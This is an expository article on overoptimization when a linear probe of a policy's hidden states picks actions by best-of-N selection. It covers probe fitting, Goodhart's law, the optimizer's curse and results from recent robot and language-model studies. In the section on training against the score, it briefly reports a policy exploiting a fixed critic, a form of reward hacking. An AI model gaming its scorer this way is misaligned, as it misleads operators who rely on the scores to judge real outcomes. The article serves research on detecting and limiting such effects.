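# Overoptimization when a probe of a policy's internal value estimate chooses its actions

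## Choosing a policy's actions with a probe of its hidden states

A value probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear one, that uses a trained AI system's internal activity to predict how well things are likely to turn out. Engineers can use the probe to choose the system's actions by sampling several possible actions, scoring each one, and carrying out the one with the highest score. This takes little compute and leaves the system itself unchanged. However, the action with the highest score tends to be one the probe overrates. Sampling more actions can therefore improve the outcome less than the scores predict. Sometimes it leads to a worse outcome than sampling fewer would have, which is called overoptimization.

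Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tried such a scheme on a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller, Pi0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out motor commands. Each time the arm needed a new plan, the researchers drew 16 short action sequences from the controller and kept the first five actions of each. A simulator played out every five-action snippet from the same starting point, and the probe scored the situation at the end of each. The arm then executed the winning snippet and the cycle began again. (The selection rule also counted the simulator's own reward and success signals, so this is a slightly mixed example.)

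### Policies and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. For each situation, or state, it gives a probability to every available action. Robot controllers and language models are both policies. A language model's action may be a single word, a click on a web page or a whole answer. A *candidate* is one action, action sequence or answer sampled from the policy for possible selection, and N is the number of candidates.

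OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines two kinds of value in terms of the return, which is the total reward the system collects. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the system starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take.

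Suppose a robot policy reaches for a drawer handle, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. It reaches from the left 75 percent of the time and succeeds on 40 percent of those attempts. It reaches from the right the other 25 percent of the time and succeeds on 80 percent of those. The action values are 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, and the state value is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Choosing the better side requires the action values, or at least their order. The state value is 0.5 whichever side the arm reaches from, so a probe could predict it accurately and distinguish easy situations from ones where the policy usually fails, without indicating which side is better.

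The *true value* of a candidate is its expected outcome if the system carries it out, for example its probability of success. Researchers mostly equate this with the action value Q, which is the expected outcome if the policy acts alone after the first step. If a selector also chooses later actions, the two differ, and a probe fitted to the outcomes of the unaided policy has a slightly wrong target.

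### Fitting the probe

Between its input and its output a neural network computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. One such list is a *hidden state*, written h, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. A linear probe turns it into a single number, the *probe score*:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and b is a constant. To find w and b, researchers run the policy many times, store its hidden states and record how each run ended.

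Ridge regression chooses the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the recorded outcome for example i. The second term penalises large weights, which matters when thousands of inputs offer so many ways to fit noise. Zhang and colleagues used ridge regression with a graded target. Every step of a failed run got 0. A step in a successful run got 0.99 to the power of the number of steps remaining, which is 1 at the finish and about 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. Their probe therefore learned to predict nearness to the finish along with success.

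Logistic regression is the common choice when the outcome is yes or no. It passes z = w·h + b through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to get a probability, and its loss penalises confident mistakes most. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, used this loss to train a scorer of language-model answers. Their scorer has two linear functions instead of one. The first scores each token (a word or piece of a word), the second sets how much that token counts, and the answer's score is the weighted average.

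The policy's own weights stay fixed throughout, so calling the result the policy's "internal value estimate" is a convenience. Pi0.5 was trained to imitate demonstrations, which did not require it to estimate success. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and that the network may not use it.

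### Giving each candidate its own score

A probe can rank candidate action sequences only if its input differs between them. Before the policy has produced anything, all 16 candidates share one hidden state, so the probe gives them all the same score.

With language models, the simplest remedy is to score the answers after the model has written them. The model computes new hidden states for every token it writes, so N answers give N different sets of hidden states to score. Guo and colleagues worked this way, and generating the text had already produced the inputs to their scorer.

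Sometimes the prompt already lists the candidate actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied language models in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to click on one of the products listed on a page. They averaged the hidden states over the words that mention each product, then fitted a linear classifier to the difference between two such averages to predict which product would lead to the higher final reward, as estimated from 40 sampled continuations for each. Because the classifier is linear, w·(h₁ − h₂) equals w·h₁ − w·h₂, so each product has its own score and anything the two averages share cancels out. In a second task, a five-by-five grid with obstacles, they took one hidden state from the end of the prompt and fitted a readout with four outputs, one per direction of movement. This second method works for a short, fixed menu of actions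 but would not work for free text.

The robot experiment instead scored the state that each candidate action leads to. A state-value probe can then replace an action-value probe, because an action's value is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the (possibly discounted) value of the next state. This method requires a way to find the next state. It can use a simulator that can return to a saved moment, or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions and adds its own errors to the probe's.

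*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) sampled seven continuations of 20 steps each from a game-playing policy, scored them, and resumed the game from the end of the highest-scoring one. With the stronger of the two policies tested, all seven continuations began with the same action at 84.9 percent of these decisions in the main setting. Most of the gain came from keeping a lucky run of events, and little from choosing better actions. A physical robot can't keep a lucky outcome this way, because its state can't be copied like the game's and it has to carry out its chosen action in the real world, where chance events may turn out differently.

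### Best-of-N

The usual selection rule is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N candidates, scoring each one, and carrying out the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. The constant b doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every candidate, and converting the scores into probabilities doesn't change their order.

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a selection rule favours high scores. It grows with N, starting from none at N = 1, where the policy acts as it normally would.

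The most that selection can gain, on average, over a random pick is the return of the best candidate minus the average return of all of them, which Admoni and colleagues call dispersion. If three candidates would earn 2, 5 and 3, the average is 3.33, so no scorer can beat a random pick by more than 1.67 on average. In the medium setting of Craftax, a survival game, selection raised their stronger policy's return by 12.8 percent. In the easy setting, the candidates hardly differed, and selection gave no measurable benefit even when the researchers tripled its frequency. When best-of-N gives a disappointing result, the reason may therefore be that the candidates were all about equally good.

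### Other things that can do the scoring

Like a probe, a *value head* can be a small layer on top of a network's hidden states. But the head is trained alongside the policy, and where the two share layers, that training shapes the hidden states so that value is easy to extract, whereas training a probe leaves them unchanged. Admoni and colleagues used a value head, so their results apply to probes only by analogy.

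A separate critic or reward model has its own network. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) describes a critic for robots, built on a vision-language model with 201 million fine-tuned parameters. The critic's input includes the proposed action sequence, so it can compute an action value without simulation. For language models, the usual counterpart is a reward model that takes only the finished text as input. Guo and colleagues compared their own scorer, which had at most 300,000 parameters, with reward models that had roughly 7 to 13 billion.

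An exact checker is a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. As long as the check captures what people want, it makes no scoring errors that selection could favor.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used programs to mark the model's answers right or wrong, and those marks were the reward. A linear probe supplied only a baseline, the expected reward on a given prompt, which the training procedure subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. The probe matched a separate critic as large as the policy. However, it estimated state value, which has the same target for every answer to a prompt, so the result gives little reason to expect that the probe could pick the best of several answers to one question.

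### Steering with a probe and training on its score

Selection leaves the policy's computation alone and acts on what comes out. *Steering* changes the computation while it runs, by adding a vector to the hidden state:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and v can be the probe's own weight vector w. Luo and colleagues found that pushing along the direction from which the probe reads value had limited and inconsistent effects on the policy's behaviour. Yet in 34 to 58 percent of the situations they examined in their grid task, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the policy chose a worse one. Selecting actions with the probe can use its better choices without having to steer the policy.

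Training the policy to raise the score is the most aggressive use. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained against a fixed critic learned to exploit it within a few hundred updates, and that starting with a better critic made no difference. Refitting the critic after every update, on states the policy now visited, kept its values in a sensible range. Best-of-N is milder because the policy never changes, so each candidate is an action it could already have produced. With many samples, though, the candidates can include very unusual actions.

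### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split it into four mechanisms:

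- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking high values of the measure also picks high values of the noise.
- Extremal: very high values of the measure occur in unusual conditions, where its ordinary relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and the intervention breaks the link to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that the measure guides decisions.

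The regressional and extremal mechanisms can arise from selection alone, so they are the main concern for best-of-N with a fixed policy. Steering along w risks the causal mechanism, since it can raise the probe score directly without changing the outcome. Training a policy on the score comes closer to the adversarial mechanism, although the policy need not have any goal beyond raising the score.

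### Overestimation and overoptimization

People use "Goodhart's law" for two different problems. *Overestimation* means that the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value on average. *Overoptimization* means that more selection pressure raises the score while the true value falls, and this fall is the *reversal*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the second term for language models by measuring the fall under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one, and attributes the difference to how often extreme errors occur.

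Invented numbers show the contrast. Let the score be a predicted probability of success, and let N rise from 4 to 64:

| | Average score of the chosen candidate | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation only | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Overoptimization | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.45 |

In the first row, the score is too high by 0.10 and then by 0.25, which makes it a poor estimate of the actual results, but the wider search was still the better choice. In the second row, the wider search made the results worse and took sixteen times as much sampling. The scores are identical in both rows, so an operator can tell the two situations apart only by having the chosen actions carried out and recording what happens.

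## What a value probe reads and how it errs

The phrase "internal value estimate" can mean three different things. In the weakest sense, a probe can decode information about outcomes from the policy's hidden states. In a stronger sense, the policy computes an estimate of value while producing its output. In the strongest sense, the policy also acts on that estimate, so changing the estimate would change the action.

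Best-of-N requires only that the value estimate be decodable, because the probe chooses the action. But a probe that detects something the policy computes and uses may be more likely to keep tracking outcomes when the candidates become unusual. This is a conjecture, and the evidence that policies compute and use such an estimate is mixed.

### Values the policy does not follow

Luo and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In their grid task, the model sees only the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, counting every unseen cell as free. This value doesn't depend on how well the model itself would navigate after the move.

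WebShop has no map to plan on, so they used sampled continuations there. To decide which products on a page to compare, they sampled 48 actions from the model and kept its top choice and up to two of the most frequent alternatives. In both tasks, they took the hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning or named an action.

The table shows how often the policy and the probe picked the better action, in percent of decisions:

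| | Both right | Only policy right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6 | 1.8 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4 | 8.3 | 43.9 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 10.3 |

In the grid, the probe was right in at least about 98 percent of decisions, and the policy in 41 to 64 percent. In WebShop, the probe was right in 80 to 84 percent, while the policy did about as well as choosing between two products at random. The values are clearly decodable, but these policies often choose actions that don't match them.

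There is also some evidence that the models compute the values. Counting the cells to the goal while ignoring obstacles ranks the moves incorrectly when the model has to take a detour, but the probe still ranked them correctly. A linear probe can't search for a path, so the network probably computed part of the value. It is hard to say how much, because another linear probe recovered all 25 cells of the observed map correctly in 72 to 80 percent of cases, and a value probe could combine the positions of the goal and the obstacles into a fair estimate of the distance.

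### Changing the estimate to change the action

Luo and colleagues tested whether the policy acts on the estimate by editing the hidden states and measuring how the odds of the probe's preferred action changed. Edits along the probe's own direction had little effect at any layer when scaled to the desired change in value. Larger edits along that direction worked only at some layers, which differed between tasks.

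Their other intervention, Natural Value Transport, starts from the way hidden states change when values change. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differ in one cell, which is blocked in one prompt and free in the other. They then looked for the matrix B that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where Δvᵢ is the difference in the moves' decoded values and Δhᵢ is the difference in hidden states. (In WebShop, the differences are between two products on the same page.) To favour an action, they added B times the desired change in value to the hidden state. This shifted the policy's preferences more consistently, especially in later layers.

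When the probe chose which action to favour, success in the grid rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for the larger Qwen. The average WebShop reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The grid test used only 100 maps, so the two smaller gains may be partly due to chance. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe scored highest, which may account for some of the improvement.

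The best direction for reading a value from the hidden state can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one entry of the hidden state equals the value plus an irrelevant signal, and another entry equals the irrelevant signal alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first, even though only the first changes with the value. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's weights therefore raises the first entry and lowers the second, a combination the policy may never produce by itself.

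Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, present more direct evidence that a policy depends on what a value probe reads. Working one layer at a time, they zeroed the 1 percent of hidden-state entries that their probe weighted most heavily. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent over four layers. Zeroing random entries instead left accuracy at 74.6 percent. Factual recall changed little.

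However, the heavily weighted entries may also have unusually large values, and removing such entries could damage the network whatever they encode. Xu and colleagues mention this possibility. One of their comparison methods, which takes the size of the activity into account, also cut accuracy sharply in one layer, to 48.2 percent.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of statements and separated the features that affect the model's answers from those that only align with the probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of learned features. Only about 12 percent of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent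 for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random features. If value probes are similar, much of a probe score may come from features that have little effect on how the policy acts.

### Values fitted to choices

Researchers can also infer values from what an agent does. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain a series of choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied it to GPT-OSS-20B in a nine-by-nine grid where the model has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They fitted a linear function g of the hidden states so that the probability of each action a was proportional to

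exp(g(state that a leads to))

The fitted function predicted 29.2 percent of the actions the model chose without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those it chose after reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the researchers kept the hidden states and the fitting procedure but replaced the model's actions with a planner's optimal ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent.

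A probe can recover the optimal ordering of actions from the hidden states much more accurately than the ordering implied by the model's behaviour. Some of the difference may be due to the random sampling of the model's actions, which no value function could predict. This is a reason to fit a probe to outcomes if it will be used to select actions, since a probe fitted to the policy's choices would tend to repeat the policy's mistakes. But a probe's success in predicting a planner's labels doesn't show that the policy holds those values, because the labels came from outside the policy.

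The belief-action gap of the title is the expected value, under values fitted to the model's own choices, that the model gives up by not taking the best action given what probes decode about its situation. Reasoning made the actions more consistent with the fitted values, reducing the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. It did not make the model's situation easier to decode, though, and the accuracy of a probe for the model's exact location fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent.

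Okcu and colleagues had as much trouble as Luo's group controlling actions through hidden states. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Changing the written reasoning worked far better. When they appended a sentence endorsing the model's second choice, the model switched to it in 62.5 percent of cases even where it had put at least 95 percent probability on the action it took without the added sentence. Other edits to the hidden states might have worked, so the 3.6 percent result doesn't prove that the decoded information goes unused.

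### Good predictions across situations, poor ranking within one

Best-of-N depends on *within-state ranking*, or how well the probe orders the candidates in one situation. Most reported accuracies are computed across many situations, so a probe can score well just by separating easy situations from hard ones, as in the drawer example.

The probe that supplies the baseline in POISE, the training method of Choi and colleagues, predicts exactly this kind of difficulty. Its input includes hidden states from one of the model's answers, but its target is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt:

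target for answer i = (sum of the other answers' rewards) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of answers sampled. Whether answer i is itself correct never enters its own target, so the fitting procedure gives the probe no reason to separate good answers from bad ones. As a measure of difficulty the probe did well. Its predictions had correlations of 0.56 to 0.87 with the measured success rates of prompts, across 20 combinations of model and dataset.

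An invented example shows how much the two abilities can differ. The policy answers correctly 90 percent of the time on the easy half of a set of tasks and 10 percent of the time on the hard half. One score gives every answer its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. Another flags 70 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, regardless of difficulty. The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Ties count as half, so a useless score gets 0.5.

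| Score | AUROC over all tasks | AUROC within a task | Success with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| Flag on the answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 56.4% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.2% |

The difficulty score assigns the same number to all four candidates, so best-of-4 picks at random and succeeds half the time, as the policy would alone. Adding candidates wouldn't raise that rate, even though the score looks much better than the flag and gives accurate probabilities on average.

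Training on each answer's own correctness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe this way on the hidden state just before a model gives its final answer to a factual question. The probe's probabilities were far more accurate than the confidence the models stated in words. But among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other, which was 0.07 to 0.24 below its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

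One reason is probably that explaining any difference in outcomes lowers the probe's fitting error, and many of those differences are between tasks. In the example above, differences between tasks account for 64 percent of the variance in success, so a probe can reduce its error a great deal by learning only how difficult each task is.

Fitting on differences between candidates, as Luo and colleagues did in WebShop, avoids this. Xu and colleagues took a related approach, training each prediction in a sequence to agree with the next one, because a probe fitted directly to the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. This encourages the probe to follow changes during an answer, though it doesn't compare rival answers.

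### Sources of error

For candidates in one situation, a probe score has three parts:

score of candidate i = true value of i + c + eᵢ

Here c is an error shared by all the candidates, and eᵢ is the additional error for candidate i. Like the constant b in the probe's formula, c doesn't affect the choice. Best-of-N favours candidates with a high eᵢ. Some of these errors are random, in the sense that fitting the probe again on fresh data would produce different ones. Others come back each time, often for a whole group of similar candidates. (Scoring the same candidate twice reveals neither kind, because a fitted probe always gives the same hidden state the same score.)

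**Noisy labels.** If a candidate succeeds 60 percent of the time, a single trial still gives it a label of 0 or 1. Averaging over more trials reduces this noise slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mean of the 40 continuations in WebShop can have a standard error of up to 0.08, and the difference between two such means up to 0.11. Products whose true values are closer than that can easily end up in the wrong order. This random noise also makes a probe look worse than it is when the label is wrong and the probe is right. The grid labels are also biased. They count unseen cells as free, so they tend to overrate moves into unexplored areas, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

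**Limited data.** With thousands of inputs, some will match the outcomes by accident. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out how much weight a linear probe gives to such accidents. They divided the hidden states into directions that vary independently of one another. The probe's weight on one direction is

w = cov / (s² + λ/n)

where s² is the variance of the hidden states along that direction, cov is their covariance with the target, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Even if the direction has no real connection with the target, chance leaves a covariance of around sσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. With no penalty, the resulting weight is about σ/(s√n). It is largest for directions along which the hidden states hardly vary.

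The penalty keeps the denominator from getting close to zero. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, which have 4,096 entries. Without a penalty, the squared error was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on new ones. With a well-chosen penalty, it was 0.27 on the training examples and 0.28 on new ones. These errors are random, but candidates with similar hidden states partly share them. A candidate whose hidden state lies unusually far out along a quiet direction can get a very large error.

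**Shortcuts.** A probe may pick up something that only correlates with success, such as answer length or the time elapsed in a task. Elapsed time is often harmless for selection, because all the candidates start at the same moment and the error goes into c. Length differs between candidates, so a probe that overrates long answers will consistently favour them. Choi and colleagues found that length predicted success less well than any of the internal signals they used. The wording of an answer can also be a shortcut. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a simple predictor based on word frequencies ranked answers to the same question about as well as a hidden-state probe did.

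Selection exposes the probe's shortcuts more often as N grows. Suppose 5 percent of candidates have a feature that the probe overrates enough to rank them first. Best-of-N will choose one of them whenever the draw includes any, which happens 19 percent of the time with four candidates and 96 percent of the time with 64. This inflates the score and may also worsen the outcome, depending on how good those candidates are and how extreme the errors get.

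**Hidden states unlike the training data.** A linear probe scores any hidden state, even one unlike those it was trained on. A new kind of task may shift all the scores together, which makes them unreliable as probabilities but leaves the ranking usable. Xi and colleagues saw something close to this when they moved a probe from trivia questions to mathematics and found that its ranking carried over but its probabilities did not. The error is more dangerous when only a few candidates are unfamiliar, because any that the probe overrates can be selected. Selection can also lead the policy into situations it rarely reached alone, where the probe had few training examples.

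**Features that do not drive behaviour.** A probe can rank candidates correctly using a feature the policy ignores, as long as that feature correlates with good outcomes. But the correlation may break in new conditions, and the probe will then misjudge every candidate that has the feature.

Testing a probe on held-out data may not reveal that its direction has little effect on the model's output. In a small network that Emneby and colleagues studied, a probe trained without a penalty predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet changing the hidden states along the first probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. Similarly, steering in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) changed a difficulty probe's reading without changing how long the model reasoned.

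## Why the chosen candidate disappoints

The candidate with the highest score usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the probe overestimates its value. On average it is better than a random candidate, but by less than its score suggests. A simple model of the probe's errors gives the size of both the real improvement and the overestimate.

### The normal model

Suppose the true values V of the candidates in one situation follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V. This standard deviation is the *spread* of the true values. The probe score S adds an error e, which is also normal, with mean zero and spread σ_e:

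S = V + e

Each error is independent of the true values and of the other candidates' errors. An error that all the candidates share doesn't affect the choice, so it is left out for now.

The scores are then normal too, with spread σ_S = √(σ_V² + σ_e²). Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1. On average, the highest of N scores exceeds the mean by

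score gain = σ_S · m(N)

To find out how much of this gain is real, consider a candidate with score s. Its expected true value is

E[V | S = s] = μ + r(s − μ), where r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

The fraction r is the score's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from true value. A high score is more likely to contain a positive error than a negative one, so the best guess of the true value lies between the score and the mean.

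Best-of-N uses only the scores. Once a candidate's score is known, the fact that it won adds no information about its true value, so the same formula applies to the winner:

true gain = r · σ_S · m(N) = ρ · σ_V · m(N)

Here ρ = σ_V / σ_S is the correlation between score and true value. The rest of the score gain, (1 − r) · σ_S · m(N), is the shortfall, the amount by which the score overestimates the winner's true value.

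*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for a robot that samples several actions and uses a separate network to choose one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that it is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

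The formula uses the correlation among candidates in the same situation, which can be much lower than a correlation measured across many tasks.

### How the gain grows with N

The function m(N) grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln N). To see why, take any positive number t. Because the exponential function curves upward, e^(t·m(N)) is at most the average of e^(t·max), where max is the largest of the N draws. That average is at most N·e^(t²/2), the sum of the averages for the individual draws. Taking logarithms gives

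m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2

and the right-hand side is smallest, at √(2 ln N), when t = √(2 ln N). As Hu and Tang warn, the bound is a poor approximation for small N. With four candidates, it gives 1.67 and the exact value is 1.03.

The table shows the case where true values and errors have the same spread, so ρ is about 0.71 and r is one half. Gains are in units of that spread.

| N | m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Score gain | True gain | Shortfall |
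|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Suppose the average candidate succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the candidates' true success rates and the probe's errors both have a spread of 5 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the winner scores 72.5 percent on average but succeeds about 66 percent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it scores about 83 percent and succeeds about 71 percent of the time. The wider search takes more than 60 times as many samples and raises the success rate by about 5 points, while the overestimate nearly doubles, from about 6 points to 11.

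In this model, the chosen candidate's true value still rises on average with every added candidate, however noisy the probe, as long as the candidates' true values vary. Gao and colleagues used this fact to interpret their experiments on language models. Independent normal noise could explain why the true reward rose more slowly than the score, but not why it eventually fell, so something else had to be wrong with the scorer.

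A better probe often helps more than a larger N. Halving the probe's correlation with true value halves the true gain at every N. The weaker probe then needs about 32 candidates to match the better probe's gain with four, and nearly 3,000 to match its gain with 16.

The gain grows slowly under other selection methods too, not only best-of-N. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that when true rewards are normal, no selection method can gain more than σ_V · √(2K), where K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers' distribution has moved from the policy's own. They also proved that if the scorer learns from M comparisons between answers, the gain grows no faster than the square root of ln M, so more labels, like more candidates, bring diminishing returns. In their experiments, scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters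 learned from the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

### No spread, no gain

If all the candidates are equally good, σ_V and the true gain are both zero. The winner's score still rises by σ_e · m(N), entirely because of error.

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) splits the gain over a random choice into two parts:

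gain = candidate opportunity − selection loss

Candidate opportunity, which Admoni and colleagues call dispersion, is how much better the best candidate is than the average one. Selection loss is how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one. In the normal model, the opportunity is σ_V · m(N) and the loss is (1 − ρ) · σ_V · m(N). With equal spreads, the probe forecasts poorly, since only half of its score gain is real, but it still captures 71 percent of the opportunity.

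When errors are large, spread matters even more than the formula may suggest, because reducing the spread also reduces the correlation. With 16 candidates and σ_e fixed at 1, cutting σ_V from 1 to 0.5 lowers the true gain from 1.25 to 0.39. More varied candidates can therefore help a great deal, provided the added variety includes better actions as well as worse ones.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options, and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the executive should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

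The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Their estimates are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85 and the chosen option falls short of it by 0.85 on average. The average shortfall rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. These are values of m(N), since equal options are the case σ_V = 0.

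Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for options worth −1, 0 and 1, but corrected it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding an error in their simulation. The decision maker picks the best of these options 73 percent of the time. With options worth −2, 0 and 2, that rises to 92 percent, and the average disappointment is still 0.21.

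The general result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write "chosen" for the candidate with the highest score and "best" for the one with the highest true value. Then

S(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ S(chosen) − V(best) ≥ S(best) − V(best)

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than the chosen one. If scores are unbiased, meaning that each candidate's score equals its true value on average over the possible errors, the last expression averages zero. The chosen candidate's overestimate therefore averages zero or more. The proof works for any error distribution that meets this condition, even if errors are correlated or differ in size between candidates.

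The chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest error among the N candidates. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses this to show that, if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the average overestimate is at most s · √(2 ln N), where s describes the size of the errors. This limit holds whatever the candidates' true values are.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. The forecast matters most when something else depends on it. In the example above, a robot that acts only when its predicted chance of success is at least 70 percent would act on a score of 72.5 percent, even though its true chance is about 66 percent. The overestimate can also spread when a system uses winning scores in later calculations, a problem reinforcement learning researchers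 call maximization bias.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what was known beforehand. In the normal model, this means replacing every score with the expected true value given that score:

adjusted score = μ + r(S − μ)

Shrinkage pulls each score toward the mean. The winner's adjusted score is then right on average, because the adjustment already accounts for the lucky error that helped the candidate win. The score needs no separate correction for the number of candidates.

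If all the candidates are equally uncertain, they have the same r, so shrinkage corrects the forecast but leaves their order unchanged. Best-of-N therefore chooses the same candidate as before.

The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.10:

| | Score | Spread of error | Reliability r | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
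| Candidate A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Candidate B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Plain best-of-N picks A because A has the higher score, but B has the higher expected true value. Most of A's lead over the average candidate is probably error.

Selecting the highest raw score can strongly disadvantage candidates that the probe scores accurately. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an example with ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows its exact worth, and the other nine are as likely to guess too high as too low. The informed bidder wins only if all nine guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a candidate with an exact score would almost never win against nine equally good candidates with noisy scores, and a small real advantage would barely improve its chances.

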